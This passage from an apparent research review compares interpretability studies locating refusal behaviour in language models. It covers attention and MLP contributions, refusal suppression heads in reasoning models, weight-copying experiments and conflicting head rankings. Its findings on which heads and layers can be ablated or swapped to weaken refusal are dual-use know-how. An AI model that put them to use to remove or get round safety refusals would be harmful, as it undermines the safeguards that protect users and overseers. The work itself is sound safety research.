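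To connect the two roles, the researchers again swapped attention outputs from harmful prompts into harmless ones, but this time restored the outputs of selected MLPs, mostly in later layers, to their original values. In Gemma4-12B, the swap alone had raised refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the MLPs brought them down to 16. In Qwen3-8B, the swap raised refusals from 11 to 39, and restoring the MLPs brought them down to 14. So in these models, much of attention's effect on refusal passes through later MLPs.

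A comparison on held-out prompts supports this more directly. Restoring later MLP outputs removed 27% of the shift towards or away from refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma4-12B. Restoring attention outputs in the same layers removed 19% of the shift in Gemma and made it larger in Llama and Qwen.

The route is less clear in some models. In Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off, restoring the MLPs removed only 11% to 19% of the shift. In Gemma, a random set of later MLPs blocked nearly as much as the selected ones (74% compared with 82% in one direction, and 84% compared with 87% in the other). This is good evidence that MLPs carry the effect in Gemma, but there is little evidence that the selected layers matter more than other later ones.

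This account explains why attention can contribute strongly to the refusal direction while MLP weights transfer more refusal. It is plausible, but nobody has fully tested it, because the three studies used different models and measures. A researcher could test it by copying weights within one of the 18 pairs and measuring how much each layer contributes to the refusal direction in the same models. The account also covers only whole layers, so it does not identify which heads recognise harm.

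### Heads in reasoning models

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* identifies a small number of refusal suppression heads, mostly in deeper layers, that reduce refusal at the cliff. Disabling 3% of the heads made harmful answers much rarer, which is evidence that some of the selected heads help suppress refusal.

The ranking has a bias similar to direct logit attribution's. The researchers trained the probe on last-layer activations, then used it to read the outputs of heads in every layer. Later layers may transform an early head's output before it reaches the last layer, so a low score doesn't mean the head has no effect. Training the probe only on the last layer could explain some of the concentration in deeper layers.

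By contrast, the heads in *When Thinking Backfires* that attend to an empty reasoning section support refusal. One list covers the end of written reasoning, and the other covers cases where the template has switched reasoning off. A Ships ranking could include heads of both kinds because its scores have no sign.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shows the refusal cliff, and Zong and colleagues copied safety-trained MLP weights into the same model. Running the refusal probe on the resulting hybrid would show whether the new MLPs prevent the drop or restore refusal after it. Until someone does this, the success of the copied MLPs is not evidence against suppression by attention heads.

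### Which disagreements remain

The maps appear to conflict most clearly over attention outputs and MLP weights, mostly because the researchers asked different questions. This probably also explains the apparent conflict over depth. Zong and colleagues find the most useful MLP weights in layers 8 to 11, while Weng and colleagues find most of the positive push towards refusal words in the last quarter of the network. A weight change in layer 8 can alter what reaches the last layers, so training may act in earlier layers than those where refusal words gain probability.

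Differences between models explain some of the rest. Zong and colleagues copied both attention and MLP weights for half of the network. In the Qwen-based model, copying the second half produced 44 refusals out of 100, and copying the first half produced 24. In the Llama pair, copying the first half produced 18 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, and copying the second half produced none. This evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that refusal sits in the middle or at the end of language models.

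Two papers may disagree about attention's role in refusal in the Qwen3 family. Siu and colleagues found that attention layers make the largest single contributions to the refusal direction in Qwen3-4B. Across six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off, Weng and colleagues found that attention's combined push towards refusal words had a median of −1.47, compared with +13.94 for MLPs. Siu and colleagues used a direction from the middle of the network, while Weng and colleagues used a word list at the output. Changing the word list reversed the sign for Qwen3-8B, so the disagreement could come from the choice of measure. Scoring every layer of one model both ways, on the same prompts, would test this.

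The disagreement between the two top-ten lists for Llama-2-7b-chat is harder to dismiss, because only the ablation changed. Each list may correctly describe the effects of its own ablation. But the label "safety head" suggests a property of the head itself, and a head that qualifies under only one ablation has not been shown to have that property.

Sampling noise could explain part of any of these differences, and the studies only partly measure it. Zhou and colleagues report that lists made with flattened attention were more consistent between datasets than lists made by shrinking outputs, but they do not give an overlap index or redraw prompts from the same source. Siu and colleagues reran their search, but on the same prompts, and Weng and colleagues bootstrapped the size of their effects but not the choice of layers. A direct test would rank individual refusal heads on several independent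 draws of prompts, and again with a separately written script. The original Ships score gives one number for each head and query, so bootstrapping the saved scores would take little compute and would be a good first step.
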